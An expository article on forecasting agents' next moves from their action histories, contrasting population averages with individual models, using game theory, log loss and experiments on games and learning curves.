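# Predicting other agents from their past actions: population averages and individual behaviour

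## What it means to predict another agent from its past actions

An agent, whether a person, a firm or a computer program, often has to predict what other agents will do next, and much of its evidence is a record of their past actions. Economists study this problem in their work on learning in games. Computer scientists call it agent modelling or opponent modelling, and the latter name comes from early work on competitive games such as chess (Albrecht and Stone, 2017). *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, the paper that gives this history, defines a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the record as input and returns a prediction of the agent's next action, its goal, or the class of behaviour it belongs to. Predictions of actions are the easiest to check because the agent soon acts.

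An action history records the actions that an agent and those it plays with have taken so far. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action given that history. Albrecht and Stone write it as P(a | H), the probability of action a after history H. This covers agents that choose partly at random as well as agents that always take the same action after a given history, giving that action probability 1. The forecaster normally sees only the actions and has to guess the policy behind them.

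An aggregate prediction is a forecast of how often a population takes each action, for example that half the players will cooperate. An individual prediction is a forecast of what one particular agent will do next, or of its whole sequence of moves. An aggregate prediction can be exactly right and still tell us nothing useful about any member of the population.

### Two repeated games

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then show the coins. The matcher takes both coins if they match, and the mismatcher takes both if they differ, so the winner gains one penny and the loser loses one. A player whose choice the opponent can foresee loses every round. The game has only one Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of policies where neither player gains by changing alone. In it, both players choose heads or tails at random with equal probability, and each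 breaks even on average.

The prisoner's dilemma gives each player a choice between cooperating and defecting. With the conventional payoffs, which Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reproduce, the points are these (the row player's come first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting gets 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. But if both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

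In a repeated game, the same players play the same game round after round, and each can look back at the earlier moves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher persuaded two colleagues in early 1950 to play a prisoner's dilemma one hundred times in a row. The political scientist Robert Axelrod later ran a tournament in which computer programs played 200 rounds against each opponent. Two programs earned 600 points each if both cooperated in every round, and 200 each if both always defected.

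Repeating a game makes more policies possible, because a player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, the program that won Axelrod's tournament. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's move from the previous round.

Tit-for-tat also shows why the history should include both players' moves. If its partner chooses each move by tossing a coin, tit-for-tat will cooperate about half the time, and its moves taken alone will look random. A forecaster who also sees the partner's moves can predict each of tit-for-tat's moves after the first round with certainty.

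### Scoring a forecast

Most of the forecasts that follow are probabilities, commonly scored by accuracy or log loss. Accuracy is how often the action given the higher probability was the one taken. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, or equivalently log 1/P(x) (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014, *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*). Lower log loss is better.

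Suppose a forecaster assigns an 80% probability to cooperation in each of ten rounds, and the player cooperates in eight of them. Guessing "cooperate" every round gives an accuracy of 80%. The log loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.223 for each cooperative move and −ln 0.2 = 1.609 for each defection, an average of 0.500 per move.

A bolder forecaster who says 99% every time still has an accuracy of 80%, since the guesses are the same. The log loss rises to 0.929 per move, because each of the two defections now has a loss of 4.605. That is worse than the 0.693 per move for a forecaster who says 50% every time and so favours neither outcome.

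Two properties make log loss convenient for studying sequences. First, a forecaster gets the lowest expected loss by stating the true probabilities, so exaggerating or hedging doesn't help. Second, losses add across moves, because the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it, and logarithms turn products into sums. A forecast of ten moves therefore gets the same total score whether we grade it move by move or all at once.

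### Three populations with one average

The members of three large hypothetical populations play the prisoner's dilemma for many rounds. In the fixed population, half the members always cooperate and half always defect. In the coin-tossing population, everyone tosses a fair coin to choose each move. In the alternating population, everyone switches between cooperating and defecting every round, and a coin toss decides each member's first move.

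In every round, about half of each population cooperates, so the aggregate prediction of 50% is correct for all three, and more data on how often people cooperate would not improve it. When applied to individual members, the same forecast has a log loss of ln 2 = 0.693 per move in each population, and its accuracy is 50% however one breaks the tie.

How much a record of past moves helps depends on the population. Suppose first that the forecaster knows which population it faces. In the fixed population, one observed move is enough to predict all later ones, because a member who cooperated once will always cooperate, and the loss drops to zero from the next move on. In the coin-tossing population, past moves don't help, and a forecaster that has seen a thousand of them still has a loss of 0.693 on the next one. In the alternating population, one observed move is again enough, but only if the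 forecaster takes the order of moves into account, since each move is the opposite of the last.

A tally of how often a member has cooperated predicts its next move poorly if the member alternates between cooperating and defecting. The classic method of forecasting an opponent uses such a tally. In this method, fictitious play, which Albrecht and Stone treat as the standard example of modelling an agent's policy, each player takes the other's past frequencies as the probabilities of the next move. After an even number of moves by an alternating member, the forecast is 50%. After an odd number, it favours the move the member has just made, which is the one move that cannot come next. After cooperate, defect, cooperate, for example, the forecast probability of defection is one third, and the member then defects, for a loss of 1.099. The tally approaches the correct long-run frequencies, but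 the forecaster's loss never falls below 0.693. The remedy in the literature is to condition the tally on some part of the history, for instance by keeping separate counts for what follows cooperation and what follows defection. This solves the alternating case, though in general the forecaster may not know which part of the history to use.

Forecasts for pairs of moves bring out the difference that forecasts for single moves hide:

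| Population | Both cooperate | Cooperate, then defect | Defect, then cooperate | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Coin-tossing | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Alternating | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses two coins to compare an agent whose action is fixed with one that chooses by coin toss. One coin is known to be fair, and the other lands either always heads or always tails. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) shows that the contrast also holds with uneven odds, by comparing two beliefs about a coin. Under the first, each toss independently has a two-thirds chance of heads. Under the second, there is a two-thirds chance that the coin always lands heads and a one-third chance that it always lands tails. Both give a one-third chance of tails on any single toss, but the chance of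 ten tails in a row is 1 in 59,049 under the first and 1 in 3 under the second.

A forecaster who does not know which population it faces needs a longer record, because it has to identify the population from how a member's moves relate to each other. If the three populations are equally likely at the start, a cooperative first move gives no evidence about which one the member comes from, since cooperation was equally likely in all of them. The forecast for the next move is still 50%. If the member cooperates again, the alternating population is ruled out, the fixed one is twice as likely as the coin-tossing one, and the forecast of a third cooperative move rises to 5/6. After ten cooperative moves in a row, the odds in favour of the fixed population are 512 to 1.

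The three populations are idealised, but language models provide close counterparts. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models make one-off decisions in a version of matching pennies. Where the two actions were equally attractive, Gemma 4 31B, playing the matcher and reasoning before it answered, picked the action listed first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each action first in half the prompts, so each action made up half of the pooled replies, although no single prompt produced a mixture. The prompts therefore correspond to the members of the fixed population.

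The alternating population appeared in a separate task without an opponent. Foster told the models to choose between two letters ten times in a row, each with probability one half, and showed them their earlier choices. Five of the six models chose the named letter 49 to 55% of the time, but did so by switching letters in 80 to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, which would happen in only about a quarter of sequences of fair coin tosses. The models came close to the coin-tossing population only when they could draw random numbers from an outside tool.

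People's play can match an equilibrium on average without being random. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009) draw this distinction in *Testing the TASP*, giving the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 as an example. They cite a 1987 experiment by Barry O'Neill in which the players' overall frequencies approached equilibrium, but their moves remained correlated with earlier ones.

### The most that a history can save

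The three cases are instances of a general result that uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy of the next action, H(next action), measures the uncertainty of a forecaster who knows only the population's frequencies. The conditional entropy, H(next action given history), measures the average uncertainty left once the forecaster has also seen the history. Crutchfield and Feldman's *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* defines the mutual information between two variables as the difference between these quantities, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing the other.

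With log loss, uncertainty and loss are the same thing. A forecaster without the history does best by stating the population's frequencies. If action a has frequency p(a), the expected loss is then −Σ p(a) ln p(a), which is the formula for entropy. A forecaster with the history does best by stating the probabilities that hold after that particular history, and the expected loss, averaged over all the histories that may occur, is the conditional entropy. Subtracting one from the other gives

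largest average saving = H(next action) − H(next action given history),

and this is the mutual information between the next action and the history. *On Experiments* (2025) derives it in this way for observations of any kind. Applied to the three populations, once at least one move is on record, the result is:

| Population | H(next action) | H(next action given history) | Most that history can save |
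|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Coin-tossing | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Alternating | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

Aggregate data determine only H(next action), the entropy of the next action across the population. The conditional entropy of the next action given an agent's history is the lowest average log loss that any forecaster with that history can achieve, and estimating it requires sequences of actions by the same agents.

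Most real agents probably fall between the extremes. Suppose half the members of a population cooperate 90% of the time and half 10% of the time, with each move independent. The average is again 50% and the entropy 0.693. After one observed move, the best achievable loss falls to 0.471, because a member who cooperated on that move will cooperate on the next with probability 0.82. With a very long record it falls to 0.325 but no lower, because even a forecaster who knows the member's type cannot predict which moves will be exceptions. The history can therefore reduce the loss by at most 0.368 per move, and the first observed move accounts for about 60% of that reduction.

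The result is an upper limit, and a forecaster can easily fall short of it. Its probabilities may be wrong, as with fictitious play against an alternating member, or it may have discarded the useful part of the record. A summary of a history can never contain more information about the next action than the history itself, and it may contain much less. In the alternating population, the full record determines the next action, but the tally after an even number of moves gives no information about it. A forecaster who keeps only tallies can't tell an alternating player from a coin-tosser at that point. Crutchfield and Feldman describe the general effect as missed regularities turning into apparent randomness.

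All this depends partly on the choice of log loss. Jiao and colleagues start from the requirement that discarding irrelevant detail about what is being predicted should never increase the measured benefit of extra information. They prove that with three or more possible outcomes, mutual information is the only measure of benefit that meets this requirement, up to a change of scale. With two outcomes, as in both games above, other measures also meet it. Another score would change the sizes of the savings, but an alternating player would still be predictable and a fair coin would still be unpredictable.

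### Four views of what to aim at

The practical importance of the ceiling is disputed. Kolumbus and Noti (2019), in *Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games*, observe that in matching pennies a player cannot win with even the best aggregate forecast, but could make money with a forecast of the opponent's next move. However, individual records are often short, and a forecaster can mistake chance runs in them for habits.

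There are four competing approaches to predicting an agent from past actions. The simplest is to apply the population's average frequencies to everyone in it. A forecaster can instead model each agent separately, fitting a policy only to that agent's own record. As a compromise, the forecaster can assume that each agent follows one of a limited set of policies and use its moves to work out which. The most recent approach is to train one predictor on all the agents' histories together and use it to infer each agent's policy from its moves so far. Kolumbus and Noti's neural networks, trained this way, beat the best fixed forecast.

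## The case for predicting the population average

Many forecasts are about a total rather than any one person. A city planning a road toll needs to know how many drivers will still take the road, and a firm considering a new market needs to know how many rivals will enter it. Such totals are usually far easier to predict correctly than one person's next move.

### Noise and short records

Individual noise cancels out in a large group. If each of 800 decisions independently has a 40% chance of going one way, the share that goes that way has a standard deviation of only 1.7 percentage points, so it will usually be close to 40%. Lasting differences between people don't make the forecast less accurate either, as long as the forecaster has the right average for the group. Errors that most people share, such as a tendency to enter markets too often, do not cancel out.

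Records of one person are also short. A forecaster who wants to know how often someone will cooperate in the long run can use the frequency in that person's record or the average of the population. If the person's true rate is p and the moves are independent, the record has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/n after n moves. The population average has an expected squared error of v, the variance of the true rates across people, however long the record is. The population average is therefore the better guess as long as

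n < (mean of p(1 − p)) / v.

The strength of this argument depends on how much people differ. If their true rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the population average predicts better than a person's own record until that record is 24 moves long. If the standard deviation is 30 points, the average predicts better only when the record contains a single move.

The choice is harder when the forecaster has to fit a model with several parameters. In *Risks of Drawing Inferences about Cognitive Processes from Model Fits*, Estes and Maddox (2005) compared fits to individuals with fits to averaged data, using recognition and categorisation experiments and simulated data. The results depended strongly on how complex the model was and how many people took part. This makes sense because a complex model can fit the noise in one person's record, and averaging over many people removes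 most of that noise.

But Estes and Maddox recovered reasonably accurate parameter values only when they fitted each person's data separately, and even then only for some parameters of a complex model. This is a bigger problem for a psychologist who hopes to learn from averages how people think than for someone who only wants to predict next month's total, because the total can be right even when the parameters are wrong.

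### Market entry games

The best-known evidence for this view comes from market entry games. The experimenter announces the capacity of a market, c, and each of N players privately decides whether to enter. In the standard version, which Pogrebna and Schade (2009), in *Innovation, Entry into Multiple Markets and Unobserved Heterogeneity*, set out, a player who stays out keeps an endowment K. If E players enter, each of them gets

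K + rK(c − E),

where r is a positive constant. Entering pays more than staying out if there are fewer than c entrants, and less if there are more.

The group is in equilibrium when exactly c players enter, because no entrant would gain by staying out and an extra entrant would earn less than by staying out. It is also in equilibrium with c − 1 entrants, because the last place pays the same as staying out. With 20 players and a capacity of 8, there are 125,970 ways to choose the eight entrants, and nothing in the game favours one way over another. Since the players can't talk to each other, one would expect the number of entrants to miss the capacity often and by a lot.

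Pogrebna and Schade report that in the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's 1988 market entry experiment, the number of entrants stayed within two of the market's capacity. Kahneman wrote that the result looked like magic. In *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players* (1995), Sundali, Rapoport and Seale used groups of 20 and found that the number of entrants quickly came into line with capacity, although the players differed considerably in how they decided.

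Rapoport, Seale and Sundali (1995), in *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games*, presented capacities in random order and tried both positive and negative payoffs for staying out. Nash equilibrium described the group's behaviour extremely well in both conditions. Individual players again followed quite different policies, and practice did not reduce the differences. If everyone had been learning to enter at random with the same equilibrium probability, their behaviour should have become more alike.

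A group can be in equilibrium even if nobody randomises. Suppose that 20 players each have a different cut-off from 1 to 20, and enter whenever the capacity is at or above it. At a capacity of 8, the players with cut-offs 1 to 8 enter. The number of entrants matches the capacity in the same way at every other level, so the group is in equilibrium in every round. As in the fixed population, a forecaster who knew only the group's rate of entry would be unsure about every player, but knowing the cut-offs would remove that uncertainty.

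The same game also has an equilibrium in which everybody randomises. A player is indifferent between entering and staying out if each of the others enters with probability (c − 1)/(N − 1), which is 37% in this example. The number of entrants would then fall between 6 and 10 in about 73% of rounds. If a group of this size stays within that range more often, some of its members probably choose more consistently than they would by randomising. Seale and Olson, in *Market Entry Decisions In An Experimental Game Setting*, call individual differences "a necessary condition to achieve equilibrium". That is too strong for the randomising equilibrium, but it is right for the other equilibria, where identical players have to act differently.

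However, the total number of entrants doesn't always match the equilibrium prediction. Pogrebna and Schade let groups of 14 enter either or both of two markets with different capacities and entry costs. Over 48 rounds, too many players entered in most rounds, and the groups did not seem to converge to equilibrium. The average participant's choices were compatible with a mixed equilibrium, but the equilibrium could not explain the differences between participants. Pogrebna and Schade also cite a 1999 experiment by Camerer and Lovallo in which coordination failed when people volunteered because they thought they were skilled. Forecasters who assume the total will be at equilibrium therefore rely on a pattern that holds in simple markets but sometimes fails in more complicated ones.

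### Equilibria as forecasts of group frequencies

Nash equilibrium is only one way to forecast a group's average behaviour. Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*, compared it with four others in 12 games. They recruited 864 students in Bonn and divided them into 108 groups of eight, with four row players and four column players in each. Everyone played one game for 200 rounds against opponents drawn at random from the other side of their group. These were the payoffs in the first game (the row player's come first):

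| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| Down | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

All five concepts describe a steady state, in which the frequencies on each side lead the other side to keep its own frequencies as they are. They differ in how they assume people respond:

| Concept | Assumed behaviour | Forecast of "left" |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Each side plays a best response to the other side's true frequencies | 90.9% |
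| Quantal response equilibrium | People make mistakes, but make costly ones less often | 88.2% |
| Action-sampling equilibrium | People recall seven moves by opponents and play the best response to them | 66.4% |
| Payoff-sampling equilibrium | People recall six payoffs from each of their own actions and choose the action with the higher total | 64.5% |
| Impulse balance equilibrium | Regret at not having chosen the other action pulls equally hard in both directions, with losses counted double | 58.0% |

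The column players actually went left 69.0% of the time. All the concepts predicted that the row players would rarely go up, and they went up 7.9% of the time.

Action-sampling shows how such a forecast comes about. For a row player, up is better than down by 1 point if the opponent goes left, and worse by 10 if the opponent goes right. Up is therefore the best response only if all seven recalled moves were left. If column players go left with probability q, this happens with probability q⁷. By the same reasoning, a column player goes left only if all seven recalled moves were down. Writing p for the probability of up, the steady state has to satisfy

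p = q⁷ and q = (1 − p)⁷,

and the solution is p = 0.057 and q = 0.664.

Selten and Chmura scored each concept by the squared distance between its forecast and the observed frequencies in each group. In the first game, the mean squared distance was 0.057 for Nash equilibrium and 0.010 for action-sampling. Because the groups differed from one another, no single forecast could have scored below 0.009. Across all the games, impulse balance was the most accurate concept and Nash equilibrium the least accurate.

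Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in a comment also called *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, corrected errors in the original analysis and found that the four alternatives to Nash equilibrium did about equally well. Selten, Chmura and Goerg replied under the same title that the two sampling concepts were still better than quantal response equilibrium. Both sides agree that other models can predict behaviour better than Nash equilibrium, but they disagree about which model predicts best. This disagreement matters less to someone who only needs to know how often each action is chosen.

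Selten and Chmura claimed that the frequencies could be predicted reasonably well without the details of how each player learned. They did not assume that a player keeps the same probabilities for 200 rounds, or that all players in a role behave alike. Players were presumably going through "complex learning processes which differ from person to person".

The behavioural scientist Ido Erev helped organise public contests, called choice prediction competitions, in which competitors made forecasts of the same kind. The organisers published the results of one experiment, and competitors submitted programs to forecast the results of a second, with new games and new participants. The 2010 contest used four-player market entry games in which payoffs depended partly on chance. For each game, a program had to forecast the entry rate, the average expected payoff and the rate at which players switched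 between entering and staying out, separately for the first and last 25 rounds. The score was the squared error divided by the sampling variance, so a perfect model would score about 1.

On the 40 published games, the equilibrium in which all players behave alike scored 22.5 (lower is better). The organisers' best model scored 1.5, though they had fitted it partly to those games. It simulated players who often repeat their last choice and otherwise rely on a few past rounds. Each simulated player also had its own tendencies, so even the best forecast of the averages came from a model that included individual differences.

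The switching rate is a useful addition because it is an average that depends on the order of moves. It separates the fixed, coin-tossing and alternating populations, whose members switch 0%, 50% and 100% of the time. A forecaster can therefore learn something about individual sequences without forecasting any one of them. However, a forecaster can still match the switching rate with the wrong mixture of people, since a group of steady players and constant switchers can have the same rate as a group of coin-tossers.

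### Language models as stand-ins for a population

Equilibrium concepts need a game in mathematical form, but a language model can read the instructions given to human participants, and its answers can serve as a forecast of what people will do. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three small open models from 2024. The human data came from more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona, who had played one-off games of cooperation and defection. In all 121 games, mutual cooperation gave each player 10 points and mutual defection gave each 5, while the payoffs for defecting against a cooperator and for cooperating against a defector varied. Some games were prisoner's dilemmas, and in others cooperation was the better choice whatever the other player did.

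Each model played each game 20 times. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to the human cooperation rates, with a correlation of 0.89 and a mean squared error of 0.031, compared with 0.78 and 0.096 for Nash equilibrium. Llama was typically off by about 18 percentage points per game, and equilibrium by about 31. Overall, Llama cooperated 40% of the time, compared with 48% for people.

This is weaker evidence of prediction than the correlation suggests. When Cera Palatsi and colleagues asked Llama for a one-word answer, its choices looked almost random. The human pattern appeared only after they had it reason in steps and used a second model to discard illogical answers. With the same procedure, Qwen's choices resembled Nash equilibrium, and Mistral's resembled neither the equilibrium nor the human pattern. Without human data, nobody would have known which of the three models to trust. Cera Palatsi and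 colleagues also published Llama's forecasts for 320 further games, but people had not played those games when the results were reported.

They compared only the cooperation rate in each game. Simulating individual participants would be much harder, they write, so they chose "the more tractable goal of capturing empirical macro-level behavioral patterns". The human rates concealed differences between players. The researchers who ran the festival experiment had sorted the players into four groups that each followed a simple rule and a fifth, 12% of the total, that followed no clear rule. In the prisoner's dilemma with the greatest temptation to defect, one group (17% of players) would always cooperate, three would always defect and the fifth would choose at random. Together they would cooperate about 23% of the time, although 88% of the players would either always cooperate or always defect.

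In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) put this kind of forecast to a harder test, using games new to both the model and the participants. They began with a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels. Both receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets an extra 20. Someone who doesn't think about the opponent asks for 20, someone who expects that asks for 19, and so on. In the original experiment, most of the 108 students asked for 17, 18 or 19. With no further instructions, 87% of the replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o were 19.

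To get a more human spread, Manning and Horton wrote ten short descriptions of a player, most of which specified how many steps ahead the player thinks. They searched for the mixture of descriptions that best matched the students. With this mixture, the extra log loss from using the model's frequencies instead of the students' own fell from 2.7 to 0.3. On two variants of the game not used in the search, it fell from 0.93 to 0.15 and from 0.95 to 0.28.

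They also tried a mixture of instructions such as "always pick 17", which matched the original game perfectly but did worse than plain GPT-4o on both variants. It is easy to fit the average in one game perfectly, and doing so doesn't show that a method will predict the average in another.

For the main test, Manning and Horton defined 883,320 games by varying the rules, drew 1,500 at random and recruited 4,500 people to play one each. They had fixed the mixture months earlier. On average, it gave people's choices 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o did, 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model and 1.38 times as much as Nash equilibrium. In the cognitive hierarchy model, players differ in how many steps they think ahead and respond to those who think fewer.

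These rivals were not very strong. The mixture gave the actual choices only 1.22 times the probability that an equal spread over all the available numbers would have, so the equilibrium and cognitive hierarchy forecasts must both have done worse than an equal spread. Manning and Horton also set the average number of thinking steps in the cognitive hierarchy at 1.5, a value from earlier research. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) analysed ten data sets in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* and put the average between 0.51 and 0.59. A lower setting might have narrowed the gap.

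Even so, the mixture generalized to a large and varied set of new games, which a table of past frequencies could not have done. It did so even though Manning and Horton knew nothing about the participants. Each participant made only one choice, so there was no action history to learn from, and no simulated player represented a particular person.

### Playing against one opponent

Kolumbus and Noti's objection, that even the best average can't beat a particular opponent, applies beyond matching pennies. In the first Bonn game, a row player who knows that column players go left 69% of the time does best by going down every round, which earns 9.31 points on average, compared with 6.90 for going up. But if this round's opponent always goes left, going down earns 9 points when going up would have earned 10, and the row player couldn't discover the mistake from any amount of further data on the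 population.

Those who forecast averages can reply that they never meant to predict individual players. Selten and Chmura expected that two people who play each other repeatedly may behave differently, because each then has to worry about being predictable. Their players met at random and anonymously, so a row player couldn't tell which opponent always went left.

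## The case for modelling each agent from its own record

A forecaster who can tell opponents apart can keep a record for each one and fit a policy to that record alone. The argument for doing so predates most experiments on repeated games and comes from psychologists who studied how animals and people learn. They noticed that a group's average progress may not resemble the progress of any of its members.

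### What averaging does to learning curves

Suppose 100 learners choose between two answers on each of 100 trials. Each learner guesses, and is right half the time, until they discover the rule in a single step. From that trial on, they are always right. The first learner discovers the rule at trial 1, the second at trial 2, and so on. Average accuracy climbs smoothly by half a percentage point per trial. At trial 50 it is 75%, but no learner performs at that level, because 50 are right every time and the other 50 are still guessing.

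The average would be the same if all 100 learners improved together by half a point per trial. But the two groups are easy to tell apart from individual records. In trials 51 to 60, more than half of the sudden learners get all ten answers right, compared with about 8% of the gradual learners.

Individual records also improve the forecasts. At trial 50, a forecaster who gives every sudden learner a 75% chance of being right has an average log loss of 0.562. A forecaster who knew which learners had found the rule would have a loss of 0.347. A learner's own record is nearly enough to tell whether they have found the rule, since a guesser has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten answers right in a row, and a single error proves that the learner had not yet found the rule.

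The psychologist William Estes stated the general problem in 1956. Infinitely many sets of individual curves can produce the same average curve, so Estes concluded that averages generally can't reveal the form of the individual curves. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* applies this warning to experiments in which people learn to sort objects by a rule. If participants discover the rule suddenly but at different times, the average for each block of trials combines people who have found it with people who haven't. Memory research still faces the same problem. When an experimenter keeps repeating a list, people get better at recalling it, and the group average improves gradually in almost every experiment. *Revisiting Hebb* (2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee gradual learning in any one person.

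Animal experiments gave the warning some support. Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam analysed individual records in 2004 and found that most animals jumped from an untrained level of responding to near their final level. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, argue that researchers had missed such jumps partly because they averaged across animals and partly because they averaged over whole training sessions, which can hide a jump even in a single animal's record.

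In experiments from Kuchibhotla's laboratory, mice learned to lick after one tone to get water and to hold back after another. On a few trials the experimenters made no water available. Early in training, the mice distinguished the tones better on these trials than when water was available. Every mouse learned the tones quickly and in much the same way, but their performance for rewards improved more slowly and varied more. The same animal can therefore show a sudden or a slow learning curve, depending on what the experimenter measures.

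Other individual records look gradual. Justin Harris of the University of Sydney fitted curves to the trial-by-trial responses of individual rats that were learning when to approach a food dispenser. The rats often began responding late, but their responding then rose relatively gradually. So the animal evidence doesn't establish that learning is sudden, but it does show that one has to look at individuals to find out. Both sides of the dispute now do so.

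Averaging can also change the mathematical form of a curve. Suppose each learner's error rate after t hours of practice is e^(−μt), where μ is that learner's speed. This is an exponential curve, on which a learner eliminates the same proportion of the remaining errors every hour. If speeds vary according to a gamma distribution with shape a and scale b, the average error rate is

(1 + bt)^(−a),

which is a power curve, on which progress slows down. With a and b both equal to 1, the average error rate is 10% after nine hours, although a learner of average speed would by then make about one error in 8,000 answers. The average slows down because fast learners soon stop contributing errors, so more and more of the remaining errors come from slow learners. A researcher who saw only the average would conclude that practice becomes less effective with time, when it is equally effective throughout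 for every learner.

In *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape*, Murre and Chessa (2023) derive the shape of the average curve for several distributions of learning speed. Averages of exponential curves tend towards power curves, and averages of power curves tend towards a different form, while averages of logarithmic curves stay logarithmic. So the distortion depends on the shape of the individual curves, which the average was supposed to reveal.

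### O'Neill's card game

The same gap between group and individual appears in games. In Barry O'Neill's 1987 experiment, each of two players secretly chose an ace, a two, a three or a joker. The first player won if both chose the joker, or if they chose different number cards. The second player won if they chose the same number card, or if exactly one of them chose the joker. Each of 25 pairs played 105 rounds together, and the winner of each round received a nickel.

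In the only equilibrium, both players choose the joker with probability 0.4 and each number card with probability 0.2, independently in every round. The first player then wins 40% of the time with any card. A joker wins if the opponent also plays a joker, which happens with probability 0.4, and an ace wins against a two or a three, which have a combined probability of 0.4. Game theorists call this minimax play because it minimises the most an opponent can win in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss.

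Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, obtained the data from O'Neill and published figures for all 50 players. These allow a direct comparison between the group and its members:

| | Equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Joker rate, first players | 40% | 36.2% |
| Joker rate, second players | 40% | 42.6% |
| Joker rate, everyone | 40% | 39.4% |
| Rounds won by first players | 40% | 41.0% |
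| Standard deviation of players' joker rates | 4.8 points | 10.5 points |
| Players who won significantly more often with some cards than others | 2.5 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Players whose choices were significantly non-random in order | 2.5 of 50 | 15 of 50 |

Only the first four rows are close to equilibrium. Players would differ somewhat by chance over 105 rounds, but the observed spread was more than twice what chance would produce. Individual joker rates ranged from 16% to 72%, and 14 players were more than two standard deviations from 40%, compared with about two expected under equilibrium play.

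A separate record of the player with the 72% joker rate could have helped their opponent. The player with that rate was the second player, so the first player could win by matching the joker. The first player won 83% of the rounds in which they played the joker and 21% of those in which they played a number card. Yet they played the joker in only a third of the rounds and won 42% overall. A forecast based on all second players would have put the second player's joker rate at 43%, which makes the joker only slightly better than a number card for the first player.

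Most players were much less extreme. After allowing for chance, the long-run joker rates of people in the same role probably had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. With differences of that size, a player's own frequency becomes a better estimate of their long-run rate than the group average after about 30 moves. But even knowing everyone's long-run rate exactly would reduce the log loss on joker choices by only about 0.016 per move, from an average of 0.67. Any larger reduction would have to come from using the order of the moves.

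In *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, Brown and Rosenthal (1990) reanalysed O'Neill's data and found strong evidence that players' choices depended on earlier rounds. Several players responded significantly to their opponents' past moves. A player who believed the opponent was randomising independently in every round would have no reason to do this, because past moves would carry no information about the next one. Brown and Rosenthal therefore concluded that the players had rejected minimax play as a model of their opponents. They also found no sign that behaviour came closer to minimax as players gained experience.

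Walker and Wooders checked the order of choices by counting runs, unbroken strings of the same choice. Of the 15 players whose sequences failed the test, 13 had too many runs because they switched too often between the joker and the number cards. Psychologists have long seen this habit in people who try to produce random sequences. A forecaster who knows about it can improve on a prediction based only on a player's overall frequency by raising the probability of a switch.

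### Are experts harder to predict?

O'Neill's players were inexperienced and the prizes were small, so the individual differences might disappear among professionals. Walker and Wooders examined this using ten matches between leading tennis players, nearly all of them finals of major tournaments. They treated each first serve as a choice between the receiver's left and right, and analysed each server separately on the two sides of the court, which gave 40 records of 55 to 99 serves. If both players mix optimally, serves in both directions should win equally often. Win rates differed significantly in only one of the 40 records, fewer than the two expected by chance.

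This is good evidence for equilibrium, but it doesn't favour predicting everyone from the average. Overall, 54% of the serves went to the left. In the 1974 Wimbledon match, Ken Rosewall served left 93% of the time from one side of the court and 50% from the other. In the 1980 final, Björn Borg served left 21% of the time from one side. Equilibrium predicts that servers will have different frequencies, because the best mixture depends on the strengths of the two players. A forecaster who can't measure those strengths has to learn the frequencies from each server's record.

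Even the tennis players switched direction too often, though their choices were closer to random than those in O'Neill's experiment. Five of the 40 records failed the runs test, and the 40 together were very unlikely to have come from independent choices.

Other results are harder to reconcile. In *Experientia Docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) brought professional footballers and college students into a laboratory, where the professionals played very close to equilibrium in a game with the same structure as one they face on the field. According to Cason and colleagues, however, Levitt and co-workers reported further experiments in 2007 in which professionals did no better than students. If Palacios-Huerta and Volij are right, a record of such a player's moves will show only how often the player chooses each one. Researchers do not agree on how many people can play this way.

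Okano (2008), in *Minimax Play by Teams*, had students in Tokyo play O'Neill's game either alone or in teams of two who discussed each move. In both conditions, the overall frequency of each combination of cards was within about two percentage points of equilibrium. The frequencies of individual teams were also close to equilibrium, while those of people playing alone were further away. But the choices of both teams and lone players remained correlated from one round to the next, so playing in a team apparently improved the proportions more than the randomness of the order.

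### Convergence in average and in behaviour

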